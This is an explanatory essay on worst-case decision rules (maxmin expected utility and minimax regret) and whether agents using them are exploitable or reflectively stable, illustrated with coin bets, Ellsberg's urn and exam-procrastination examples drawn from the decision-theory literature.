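# Minimax decision rules and the reflective stability of agents that do not maximise expected utility

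## What are worst-case decision rules, and what is reflective stability?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its options will lead to. Under the standard rule, the agent assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of each option, uses them to calculate the option's average value, and chooses the option with the highest average. A worst-case decision rule suits an agent that cannot settle on one assignment of probabilities. The agent considers a range of assignments, works out how badly each option could do across that range, and chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have all defended such rules, mostly for cases where the evidence is too thin to support exact probabilities.

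Critics have long argued that an agent that departs from maximising expected utility can end up paying for things it could have had for free, or will want to rewrite itself as a different kind of agent. If they are right, a clear-headed agent would use a worst-case rule only temporarily, if at all. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which worst-case rule the agent uses, how it learns from evidence, and what "stable" means.

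### Expected utility and independence

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by one probability distribution. If p(s) is the probability of a state of the world s, and u(a, s) is the utility of taking option a in that state, then

EU(a, p) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s), summed over all states s.

An expected utility maximiser always takes the option with the highest EU. The literature often calls it a Bayesian, because it also revises p by Bayes' rule when it learns something. Such an agent can still be cautious about money. A person who maximises expected utility may prefer a certain $1 billion to a 50% chance of $10 billion, since the later billions add much less to their life than the first. The LessWrong post *ambiguity aversion in humans is a bias* (Soares, 2014) uses this example to distinguish ordinary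 risk aversion from a dislike of unknown probabilities. Worst-case rules express the latter.

Why take the average, when an agent could do many other things with its probabilities? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning options that yield various prizes with stated probabilities, and proved that an agent behaves as an expected-utility maximiser exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets them out. Under completeness, the agent can rank any two lotteries. Under transitivity, an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity means that for any lottery ranked between a better one and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good.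 The remaining condition is independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same probability, never reverses the preference between them. In symbols, for any lotteries L1, L2 and L3 and any probability p above zero,

L1 ≽ L2 if and only if {L1, p; L3, 1 − p} ≽ {L2, p; L3, 1 − p},

where ≽ means "is at least as good as" and the braces describe a lottery that yields its first prize with probability p and its second otherwise.

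Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee. Now someone tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, brings the agent water whatever it ordered. The order matters only if the coin lands heads, and then the choice is again between tea and coffee, so the agent should still order tea. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which covers situations without stated probabilities, includes a closely related condition called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same results whenever some event does not occur, the preference between them should depend only on their results when it does occur.

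Decision theorists defend conditions like these partly by showing what happens to agents that violate them. The best-known example is the money pump, a series of choices, known in advance, in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the textbook case for transitivity. An agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. It starts with A, trades A for B and B for C, then pays a dollar to exchange C for A. It has followed its own preferences at each step and ended up where it started, minus a dollar. Independence needs a different argument, based on what an agent does over time as its information changes, because an agent can violate independence without having cyclic preferences.

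### Sets of priors

A set of priors is the collection of probability distributions that an agent treats as possible when it has no single one. Philosophers also call it a credal set, and statisticians speak of imprecise probabilities, as Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, notes in a survey of the field. For an agent with a set of priors C, an option has a separate expected utility for each distribution in the set. Maxmin expected utility, or MMEU for short, is the rule that picks the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest:

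choose the option a that maximises min EU(a, p), where the minimum runs over all p in C.

The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the size of C. If C holds just one distribution, the agent maximises expected utility. If C holds every distribution, including those that make the worst outcome certain, the agent judges each option by its worst possible outcome and ignores likelihood. The interesting cases lie between these two. Hill also reports that, among agents with the same utilities, one is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when its set of priors contains the other's. This complicates the reading of C as a plain record of belief, because two people with identical evidence could use different sets if one is less averse to uncertainty.

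Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin gave an early statement of the rule in 1982, in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making*. Their agent first discards the probability distributions it considers too unreliable, then applies MMEU to the rest. They motivated the rule with an example of three tennis matches, which Soares retells. In the first, the players are evenly matched and the bettor knows it. In the second, the bettor knows nothing about either player. In the third, the bettor knows that one player is far better, but not which one. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either player gives each a one-half chance of winning in all three matches, and so does not care which match an even-money bet is on. Many people would rather bet on the match they know to be balanced. MMEU yields that preference if the set of priors for the balanced match contains only one half, while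 the set for the lopsided match ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Economists usually credit the rule to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who in 1989 found the axioms that characterise it.

### Two bets on one coin

Soares gives a small example of an MMEU agent, in which a character named Sir Percy defends the rule. Someone has tossed a coin that may be weighted, and the agent knows only that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Bet 1 costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads. Bet 2 costs the same and pays $1.10 if it landed tails. For simplicity, one cent is worth one unit of utility.

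If h is the probability of heads, bet 1 has an expected value of 110h − 50 cents and bet 2 has an expected value of 110(1 − h) − 50 cents. Both formulas are linear in h, so we can find the worst case by checking only the two ends of the interval.

| Option | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected, h = 0.4 | Expected, h = 0.6 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +60 | −50 | −6 | +16 | −6 |
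| Bet 2 | −50 | +60 | +16 | −6 | −6 |
| Both bets | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An MMEU agent offered only bet 1 compares −6 with 0 and refuses. It refuses bet 2 alone for the same reason. It accepts the two as a package, because one of them must win and the pair pays 10 cents however the coin landed.

Anyone would take the pair, but no single prior can explain refusing each bet separately. A Bayesian refuses bet 1 only if 110h − 50 is at most zero, which means h is at most 5/11 (about 0.455), and refuses bet 2 only if h is at least 6/11 (about 0.545). No value of h meets both conditions. More simply, the expected values of the two bets add up to 10 cents for every h, so at least one of the bets must be worth 5 cents or more.

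This proof assumes that the agent learns nothing about the coin from being offered a bet. Soares points out that real bets come from people who expect to win them. A Bayesian agent that suspects the bookmaker knows how the coin landed will lower its probability of heads when offered bet 1 and its probability of tails when offered bet 2, and may well refuse both. It would then behave just like the MMEU agent, so the example distinguishes the two only if the Bayesian trusts that the offers are not based on knowledge of how the coin landed.

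The agent's preferences over these bets also violate independence. It prefers refusing (0) to bet 1 (worst case −6). Now mix each of these options with bet 2 at probability one half, by tossing a second coin known to be fair. The mixture of bets 1 and 2 has an expected value of 5 cents whatever h is, because the two dependences on h cancel. The mixture of refusing and bet 2 has a worst case of −3. The agent therefore prefers the mixture containing bet 1, even though it prefers refusing to bet 1 alone. Its preference reverses because bet 2 insures bet 1 against uncertainty about h. Independence rules out this reversal, since it requires that mixing both options with bet 2 leave the preference between them unchanged.

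In the post, the narrator asks Percy whether he will end up poorer than someone who takes good bets as they come. Percy replies that he gladly takes the pair of bets, and that he does better in the worst case. The narrator reasonably objects that many opportunities arrive one at a time and then disappear, so an agent that waits for the matching half of a package may wait a long time.

### Minimax, maximin and regret

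A "minimax" rule minimises the maximum loss, and a "maximin" (or "maxmin") rule maximises the minimum gain. The two rules make the same choice because a loss is a gain with the sign changed.

Minimax regret is another worst-case rule, which picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Suppose the agent again faces bet 1 on its own. If the probability of heads is 0.4, taking the bet leaves it 6 cents worse off, in expectation, than refusing. If the probability is 0.6, refusing leaves it 16 cents worse off, in expectation, than taking the bet. These are the largest shortfalls for each option, so a minimax-regret agent accepts the bet that an MMEU agent turns down. By symmetry, the minimax-regret agent also accepts bet 2. A claim about one rule may therefore not hold for the other, even when both use the same interval for the coin. Adding or removing other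 options can also change an option's regret, because regret is measured against the best available option, but it doesn't change the option's lowest expected utility.

### Ellsberg's urn

This literature began with an observation about people that Daniel Ellsberg made in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A person chooses between a prize if the next ball drawn is red (bet 1a) and the same prize if it is black (bet 1b). Then, with a new urn described in the same way, the person chooses between a prize if the ball is red or yellow (bet 2a) and the same prize if it is black or yellow (bet 2b).

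| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1b | black | between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
| 2a | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 |
| 2b | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people choose 1a and then 2b. An MMEU agent that treats every mix of black and yellow as possible does the same, because its worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 with 1a and 0 with 1b, and 2/3 with 2b and 1/3 with 2a. A Bayesian who applies the same probabilities to both urns cannot strictly prefer both 1a and 2b. Preferring 1a to 1b implies that red is more probable than black, while preferring 2b to 2a implies that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more probable than red. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize on yellow added to each.

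This pattern is called ambiguity aversion, which means preferring bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones in a way no single prior can explain. Hill notes that later experiments have confirmed Ellsberg's observation, but that people are not always ambiguity averse. When an urn may hold balls of ten colours instead of two, many would rather bet on the unknown urn. Soares also observes that someone who thinks the organiser fills each urn to pay out as little as possible should choose 1a and 2b on ordinary Bayesian grounds. The urn example therefore clearly shows that an agent could have preferences no prior captures, but it is weaker evidence that people who choose this way are following MMEU.

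### Cycles, money pumps and stability

Critics who call worst-case choosers incoherent may be making any of three separate charges: that the agent's preferences are circular, that others can take its money, or that it would want to be a different sort of agent.

Cycles concern preferences at a single moment. An MMEU agent's preferences cannot be cyclic, because it ranks options by a single number, each option's lowest expected utility. Hill makes the same point in terms of axioms, saying that the rule keeps a complete and transitive ranking but gives up the sure-thing principle.

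A money pump, by contrast, needs a series of choices. Circular preferences invite one, but an agent with circular preferences may see where the trades are heading and decline the first. An agent with no circle in its preferences may still pay, if what it learns between one trade and the next changes its ranking. Everything then depends on how the agent approaches choices that it has yet to make, and decision theorists distinguish three ways of doing so:

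- A naive agent starts on whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether it will later want to carry the plan out.
- Sophisticated choice means predicting one's own later choices and choosing now the best course that will in fact be followed.
- Resolute choice means choosing the best whole plan at the start and keeping to it without re-evaluation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens unbound and then sail home. A naive Ulysses sails unbound and never leaves the island. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees this and orders his crew to tie him to the mast. Resolute choice is harder to picture in his case, because the song changes what he wants. According to the entry, defenders of resolute choice have in mind agents whose preferences are stable but violate independence. An MMEU agent can have such preferences.

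The main argument against such agents uses two further terms. Dynamic consistency means carrying out, at each later point, the plan judged best at the start. Separability means choosing at each point only by what is still possible from there. (Decision theorists often call this consequentialism, and some use "separability" for the different idea that outcomes in different states of the world contribute independently to an option's value.) In a series of papers from 1976 to 1988, Peter Hammond argued that an agent can have both properties in every decision problem only if its preferences have the expected-utility structure. His argument assumes that the agent learns by Bayes' rule and that its tastes do not change. Under these assumptions, an agent that violates independence must, in some problem, either abandon its original plan or let possibilities that are no longer open influence what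 it does. Hammond's result does not by itself show that the agent loses money or that it would choose to change.

An agent is reflectively stable if, judging by its own decision rule, it sees no gain in replacing that rule. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study nearly the same property under the name "tiling". A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. They are interested in artificial agents that might remove their own safeguards, but they also treat tiling as a test of rationality in general, since a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. Yudkowsky's definition in *Reflective stability* is stricter, requiring that a stable agent build only successors that think as it does in the relevant respect. A satisficer, an agent content with any plan whose expected utility clears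 some bar, can meet the first definition but not Yudkowsky's. If its present rule already clears the bar, it sees nothing to gain by changing, but it would also accept becoming a maximiser.

Stability in either sense is compatible with terrible goals. Yudkowsky gives the example of a stable agent that cares only about making paperclips and therefore builds only other paperclip makers. An agent can also be safe from exploitation without being stable. If it refuses every trade, it will never lose money to a money pump, but it may still calculate that it would do better under another rule.

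The test also needs a restriction on the problems that the agent faces. If someone offers a million dollars to any agent that gives up its decision rule, nearly every agent that likes money will accept, and we learn nothing about the rule from that. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that problems are fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it decides.

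## Do worst-case rules produce preference cycles?

The simplest money pump works only on an agent with cyclic preferences. An MMEU agent never has these, but a minimax-regret agent can if it compares options two at a time.

### Why MMEU has no cycles

An MMEU agent values an option f at V(f), its lowest expected utility over the set of priors. The agent likes f at least as much as g exactly when V(f) ≥ V(g), so its preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. To trade from A to B to C and back to A, the agent would need V(A) < V(B) < V(C) < V(A), which is impossible. This holds whichever distributions the set contains.

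Fees do not change this. A fee of ε, paid in every state, lowers an option's expected utility by ε under every prior, so it lowers V by exactly ε. If the agent pays only for trades that raise V after the fee, V rises with each trade. But completing the cycle would leave the agent with A minus three fees, and V would be V(A) − 3ε, which is lower than where it started. The agent must therefore refuse at least one of the trades. This argument assumes that the agent learns nothing between trades that would change its set of priors, and with it V(A).

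### The axioms behind the rule

What must an agent's preferences be like for it to count as an MMEU agent? Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave a complete answer, which they published in a journal in 1989. They consider preferences over acts. An act assigns a lottery with known probabilities to each state of the world, and a constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. To mix two acts, one mixes their lotteries state by state. The axioms are:

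- Weak order: the preferences are complete and transitive.
- Certainty-independence: the agent prefers f to g if and only if it prefers a mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that constant act.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of f and h is worse.
- Monotonicity: if f gives at least as good a lottery as g in every state, the agent likes f at least as much as g.
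- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any mixture of the two at least as much as f.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

The theorem is that an agent satisfies the first five axioms exactly when it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors, for some utility function. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures never changes an act's lowest expected utility, since the expected utility under a mixture lies between the expected utilities under the priors being mixed. Non-degeneracy makes the set unique, so in principle an observer could work it out from the agent's choices.

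Certainty-independence weakens the independence axiom. Full independence allows the third option in the mixture to be any act, while certainty-independence requires a constant act, which pays the same whatever happens. In Soares's coin example, the MMEU agent would rather refuse than take bet 1, but mixing both options half and half with bet 2 reversed that preference. If each is mixed with a sure gain of 20 cents instead, the worst cases become 7 cents for bet 1 and 10 cents for refusing, so the agent still prefers to refuse. Bet 2 wins whenever bet 1 loses, so it is a hedge rather than a constant act.

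Behind both results is a fact about minima. For any acts f and g,

V(½f + ½g) ≥ ½V(f) + ½V(g),

because the prior that is worst for f need not be worst for g. If g is constant, every prior gives it the same expected utility and the two sides are equal. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to full independence because it ignores hedging. They add that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary one, so their preferences are less likely to reverse. Uncertainty aversion completes the account by fixing the direction in which hedging can matter. The agent is indifferent between bets 1 and 2, for example, but prefers their half-and-half mixture to either.

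Expected-utility maximisers satisfy all these axioms too. For them, a mixture of two equally good acts is exactly as good as either. MMEU therefore gives up only the part of independence that covers mixing with acts whose value depends on the state.

The proof starts with constant acts, for which certainty-independence amounts to ordinary independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the utility function. Every other act gets the value of the constant act that the agent considers equally good. The axioms then imply that this value rises by k when the act's utility rises by k in every state, scales in proportion to the act's utilities, and is never reduced by hedging. Gilboa and Schmeidler use a separation theorem from geometry to show that any such valuation is the lowest of a family of weighted averages, whose weights are the priors.

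### How minimax regret can go in a circle

Gilboa and Schmeidler note that their theorem concerns statistician Abraham Wald's minimax loss rule, not minimax regret. The difference matters in the following example, where the agent assigns no probabilities to the three states and considers only the worst state for each option.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
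| a | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Maximin, which is MMEU with every distribution in the set of priors, ranks b first, then a, then c. Now suppose that a minimax-regret agent must choose between a and b. The best available results in the three states are 4, 2 and 2. Option a falls short of these by 0, 1 and 1, while b falls short by 2, 0 and 0. The largest shortfall is 1 for a and 2 for b, so the agent prefers a. The other pairs work the same way:

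| Choice | Largest regrets | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | a: 1, b: 2 | a |
| b or c | b: 1, c: 2 | b |
| c or a | c: 1, a: 2 | c |

The agent prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. When all three options are available, the best results in the three states are 4, 2 and 3. The regrets are then (0, 1, 2) for a, (2, 0, 1) for b and (1, 2, 0) for c. Each option has a maximum regret of 2, so the agent is indifferent among them. If it can also roll a die to pick one of the three with equal probability, its expected regret is 1 in every state, so it prefers the die to any single option.

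The cycle arises because the standard of comparison changes with the menu. In state 3, adding c raises the regret of choosing a from 2 to 3. An agent that prefers a to b when only those two are available can therefore lose that preference when c is added, even though a and b have not changed. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats this menu dependence as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity.

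### What each rule gives up

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares rules for choosing without probabilities by the axioms they satisfy. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) restates and extends Milnor's results. Maximin and minimax regret both give a complete and transitive ranking within any one menu, ignore the labels of states and options, and rank one option above another if it is better in every state. Splitting a state into two with identical payoffs changes neither ranking, so neither rule can treat the number of states as a guide to probability.

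Maximin and minimax regret differ on two axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives and independence. Under the first, adding an option to the menu never changes the ranking of the options already there. Maximin satisfies this axiom but only the certainty version of independence. Minimax regret satisfies full independence, but a new option is guaranteed to leave its ranking unchanged only if, in every state, some option already on the menu is at least as good. Option c does not meet this condition because it is the best option in state 3.

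Milnor's treatment of regret used a related condition, which TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call bonus invariance. If every option pays the same extra amount in some state, the choice should stay the same, because the agent gets that bonus whatever it does. Suppose every option in the example pays 3 more in state 2. Option c now pays 3 in every state, and the maximin ranking changes from b, a, c to c, b, a. The regrets do not change, because the best result in state 2 also rises by 3.

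In Ellsberg's urn, the second pair of bets is the first pair with a bonus of this kind, a prize on yellow, added to both bets. A minimax-regret agent that considers each pair separately must therefore rank the bets the same way in both pairs. It cannot make the pattern of choices that led many economists to worst-case rules.

Puppe and Schlag also find that the axioms used to justify both rules single them out only if the payoff ranges of different states overlap. For example, if every outcome in a boom is better than every outcome in a recession, the axioms for maximin are also compatible with a rule that ignores the recession.

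### When can someone exploit the cycle?

Suppose the minimax-regret agent holds a. A trader offers c in exchange for a, then b for c, then a for b, and charges 0.4 for each trade. If the agent treats each offer as a separate choice between two options, it accepts all three, because accepting has a regret of 1.4 and refusing has a regret of 1.6 in each case. It ends up holding a again but has paid 1.2 in fees, so it is worse off in every state than when it started. The same happens with any fee below 0.5.

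Now suppose the agent measures regret against the full menu of a, b and c throughout. All three options have a largest regret of 2, and paying for a trade raises this to 2.4, so the agent refuses the first offer. In general, if the menu is fixed, each option's largest regret is a single number, so the argument that protects the MMEU agent also applies here.

An agent can also avoid the cycle if it knows all three offers in advance. It can then choose between four plans: keep a, stop at c, stop at b, or complete the cycle. Their largest regrets are 1.6, 1.6, 2.8 and 2.8, so an agent that makes a resolute choice never completes the cycle. An agent that makes a sophisticated choice considers only the plans it will in fact carry out, and works backwards. It foresees that it would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would mean ending up with a instead of c and paying further fees. It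 therefore refuses the second trade. It pays only the fee for c, which is not a sure loss because c is better than a in state 3.

An agent that cannot anticipate future offers can still escape the cycle if it remembers what it gave up. After swapping a for c, it still counts a among its options when it compares the regret of keeping c with that of accepting the trader's offer of b. Keeping c then has a regret of 1.6 and moving to b has a regret of 2.8, so it keeps c. The trader can exploit the cycle only if the agent both forgets its past options and fails to anticipate future ones. This does not settle whether an agent ought to remember its past options.

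### Options the agent has already given up

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, study agents that minimise regret over a series of choices. They use the term "forgone opportunity" for a plan that was available at the start but that the agent's own actions have since ruled out. Their main example is a student with an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam may be hard or easy, and she has no probabilities for either case. The numbers below fit their conditions.

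| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, study | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Play, study | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Play, play | 3 | 9 | 8 |

On the first day the student plays, intending to study on the second. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that plan from the menu, the best remaining results are 5 and 9. Studying now has a regret of 4 and playing has a regret of 2, so she plays again. She procrastinates even though she has learned nothing about the exam and her tastes have not changed. If she keeps the forgone plan on the menu, studying still has a regret of 6 and playing a regret of 8, so she studies as planned. An agent using maximin would also study on the second day, because its values for the remaining plans, 5 for studying and 3 for playing, do not depend on the menu.

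Halpern and Leung prove that this holds in general. If the agent measures regret against the same menu throughout and gets no new information, a plan that was among the best at the start remains among the best for as long as it is available. This is because each plan's regret stays the same while the agent's choices only remove plans from the set it can still carry out, so a plan with the lowest regret in the original set also has the lowest regret among those that remain.

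This protection makes the agent non-separable, because its choices now depend partly on options it can no longer take. Critics such as Hammond regard caring about lost options as irrational. Halpern and Leung reply that people often care about them, for instance when they compare a job offer with the career they could have had, and that the student who remembers arguably behaves more rationally than the one who forgets. They also show that two decision problems can be identical from the second step onwards and still have different best plans for a regret minimiser at the start, because they differed in an option that is now gone. An agent that ignores the lost option must act the same way in both problems, so it will break its plan in one of them. Ignoring lost options does have the practical advantage of leaving fewer plans to compare.

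New information can break the guarantee even when the menu is fixed. Suppose the menu contains only plans f and g, and in every state one of them is better. The regret is 9 for choosing f where g is better, and 10 for choosing g where f is better. Every prior gives each case a probability of one half, so the expected regrets are 4.5 for f and 5 for g, and the agent picks f. It then receives news that makes the probability that g is better range from 0.3 to 0.9 across the updated priors. The worst-case expected regret is now 8.1 for f and 7 for g, so the agent switches to g.

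Halpern and Leung show that to rule out such reversals, the regret the agent assigns to a plan beforehand must equal the worst-case average of the regrets it would assign after each thing it might learn. A single prior always meets this condition, but a set of priors meets it only if the set has a special structure, similar to one economists had already found for MMEU. They concede that the sets of priors in real problems often lack this structure.

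Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton argued in 1993 that, given a few axioms, only Bayesian beliefs allow dynamic consistency. Halpern and Leung reply that minimax regret violates one of those axioms, which requires that an agent's preference for betting on one event over another not depend on the size of the stakes. In their counterexample, the agent is indifferent between betting on two events when the prize is 10 for winning and 7 for losing. When the prizes are 20 and 1, the largest regrets are 16.5 and 16, so the agent prefers to bet on the second event. The theorem therefore does not apply to minimax regret, but a critic could fairly count this sensitivity to stakes as another objection to the rule.

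Statisticians face the same difficulty when they use minimax regret to decide in advance how to act on data. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, give the example of a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug whose trial results satisfy it. If the regulator starts by treating every distribution as possible, and the data could have arisen in any state, then conditioning each distribution on the data still leaves every distribution possible, so the regulator learns nothing. Lim and Park show that one can justify the original rule by updating a particular "least favourable" prior. But that prior depends on the decision problem and the available rules, and the regulator may see no reason to believe it.

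MMEU avoids menu-dependent preferences, but it can still be inconsistent over time. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment. They do not constrain how its ranking on Monday relates to its ranking on Tuesday, after it has heard some news and revised its set of priors. The agent can therefore abandon on Tuesday the plan it thought best on Monday, even if neither ranking contains a cycle.

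## Why would a worst-case agent want to change itself or avoid information?

An MMEU agent may abandon a plan after hearing news that gives it no information about what it was unsure of. It can often foresee this, and by its own rule it should then be willing to pay to avoid the news.

### A price for not looking

A commenter on Soares's LessWrong post made this point by adding a second coin to his example. The agent still knows only that the mystery coin landed heads with some probability h between 0.4 and 0.6. A bookmaker now tosses the second coin, which the agent knows is fair, to decide which bet to offer. If the fair coin lands heads, he offers bet 1, the 50-cent bet that pays $1.10 if the mystery coin landed heads. If it lands tails, he offers bet 2, the matching bet on tails.

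Suppose the agent must accept or refuse before it sees the fair coin. It has an even chance of getting either bet, so the expected value of accepting is

½(110h − 50) + ½(110(1 − h) − 50) = 5 cents.

The terms in h cancel, so accepting is worth 5 cents under every prior in the set, and the agent accepts. Suppose instead that the agent first sees the fair coin land heads. The two coins are independent, so prior-by-prior updating leaves the range for h at 0.4 to 0.6. Bet 1 has a worst case of −6 cents, so the agent refuses it. If the fair coin had landed tails, the agent would have refused bet 2 for the same reason, so it knows before looking that it will refuse either way.

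If someone offers the agent a look at the fair coin, it will decline, because looking leads to nothing and not looking leads to 5 cents. It would pay any fee below 5 cents to avoid looking, and just as much to turn itself into an agent that takes whichever bet comes up. By the standard of MMEU, the agent gains if it stops following MMEU, so it is not reflectively stable.

An agent that takes both bets gains 10 cents for certain. Another reader objected that the uncertainty cannot cancel in this way when the agent gets only one of them. The amount is still uncertain, because an agent that accepts without looking gains 60 cents or loses 50, but its chance of winning is ½h + ½(1 − h), which is one half whatever h is. The fair coin turns an unknown chance into a known one, and MMEU treats known chances just as expected utility does.

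If the agent could settle in advance what to do after each result, it would have four plans:

| Plan | Expected, h = 0.4 | Expected, h = 0.6 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either bet | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Accept only bet 1 | −3 | +8 | −3 |
| Accept only bet 2 | +8 | −3 | −3 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that looks ends up refusing both bets, although it ranks accepting either bet above that.

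A Bayesian has no reason to pay to avoid looking. If it is sure that h is 0.5, it accepts either bet and expects 5 cents whether or not it looks. If it is sure that h is 0.6, it can look, take bet 1 when that comes up and refuse bet 2. It then expects 8 cents, so looking is worth 3 cents to it. Looking is therefore harmless or useful to an agent that acts on any single prior in the set. The MMEU agent avoids looking only because of what it expects to do afterwards.

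The conflict arises only when the interval is fairly wide. If h lay between 0.46 and 0.54, each bet would gain 0.6 cents in the worst case, and the agent would accept both before and after looking. Once the lower end drops below 5/11, the agent refuses after looking, and the most it would pay not to look jumps from zero to 5 cents.

The example also poses no problem for minimax regret. An agent using that rule accepts either bet after looking, as it did in Soares's original version. Accepting either bet is also the plan with the lowest maximum regret in advance (3 cents). Halpern and Leung found that other information can still make a minimax-regret agent reverse a plan.

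The figure of 5 cents also depends on the agent averaging over the fair coin before it looks for the worst value of h. If it took the worst case of each bet separately and then averaged those, accepting would be worth −6 cents from the start. It would refuse both before and after looking at the coin, and so would have no reason to avoid looking. Some people may think this way. Experimenters often ask participants for several choices and pay for one of them at random, which should give an ambiguity-averse participant the same kind of hedge as the coin and so hide the aversion. *Randomize at your own Risk* explains that the hedge works only if participants treat the choices and the random draw as a single problem, and if the uncertain event is settled before the draw. Most experimenters use the method to measure ambiguity aversion anyway, with varying success, which suggests that at least some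 participants consider each choice in isolation. Such people are consistent, but they turn down a gamble that is worth 5 cents under every prior in the set.

### How news can widen uncertainty

Before the agent looks at the fair coin, its probability of winning is exactly 0.5. Afterwards, the probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, whichever way the coin landed. Statisticians call it dilation when the range of probabilities for an event gets wider after every possible observation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman wrote about it in 1993.

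Dilation cannot happen with one prior, because the probability of winning before the look must equal the average of the probabilities after it, weighted by the chance of each result. If h is 0.6, the probability of winning is 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails, which averages to 0.5. If h is 0.4, the two probabilities are swapped. Every prior in the set satisfies this constraint, but the worst case comes from a different prior in each branch. The agent refuses bet 1 because the mystery coin may favour tails, and it would refuse bet 2 because the same coin may favour heads, although no single value of h justifies both refusals.

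Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, retell a more extreme case from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The results might always match, or always differ. Before the agent learns the first result, the probability that the second toss lands heads is one half. Afterwards, it could be anything from 0 to 1. This wider range reasonably describes what the agent knows, because it has learned how the first toss landed but nothing about how the second depends on it. Using that range to make choices, however, causes problems.

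Grünwald and Halpern give a case where a worst-case agent chooses badly. The agent must predict whether Y is 0 or 1, and loses one unit if it is wrong. It knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it sees a signal X, but it doesn't know how X relates to Y, so its set contains every joint distribution that gives Y = 1 a probability of 2/3. The best plan in advance is to ignore the signal and always predict 1, which has an expected loss of 1/3. After either signal, however, the updated set contains every possible distribution for Y. The agent then minimises its worst-case expected loss by tossing a fair coin to choose its prediction, which has an expected loss of 1/2. Before it sees the signal, the agent plans to ignore it but knows that it will predict at random instead.

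Prior-by-prior updating can also waste good evidence, because it never discards a prior for having predicted the evidence badly. Another example from the same paper, with illustrative numbers filled in, has two priors:

| | First prior | Second prior |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that X = 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Chance that Y = 1, given X = 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Chance that Y = 1, given X = 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

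Under both priors, Y is 1 about 98% of the time, so an agent that always predicts 1 will be wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose the agent sees X = 0, which is almost certain under the first prior and very unlikely under the second. One would naturally take this as evidence for the first prior and confidently predict 1, but prior-by-prior updating doesn't favour either prior. The chance that Y is 1 is now 0.99 under the first prior and 0.01 under the second, so the agent minimises its worst-case chance of error by tossing a coin.

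### Who chooses the probabilities, and when?

Grünwald and Halpern deny that the agent in such cases is really inconsistent. They treat a worst-case decision as a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set and gains whatever the agent loses. The apparent change of mind comes from switching between two versions of this game. If the bookie must pick before the signal arrives, the agent's best strategy is the plan that was best in advance, and it remains best after the signal. If the bookie can pick after seeing the signal, the agent's best strategy, both before and after the signal, is to condition every prior on the signal and then apply the worst-case rule.

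In the second game, free information can hurt the agent because the bookie learns the signal too and may be able to use it better. In the fair-coin example, a bookie who waits can set h at 0.4 after heads and at 0.6 after tails, so the agent has a 40% chance of winning whichever bet it gets. Refusing is then correct from the start, and the agent does not give up 5 cents by doing so.

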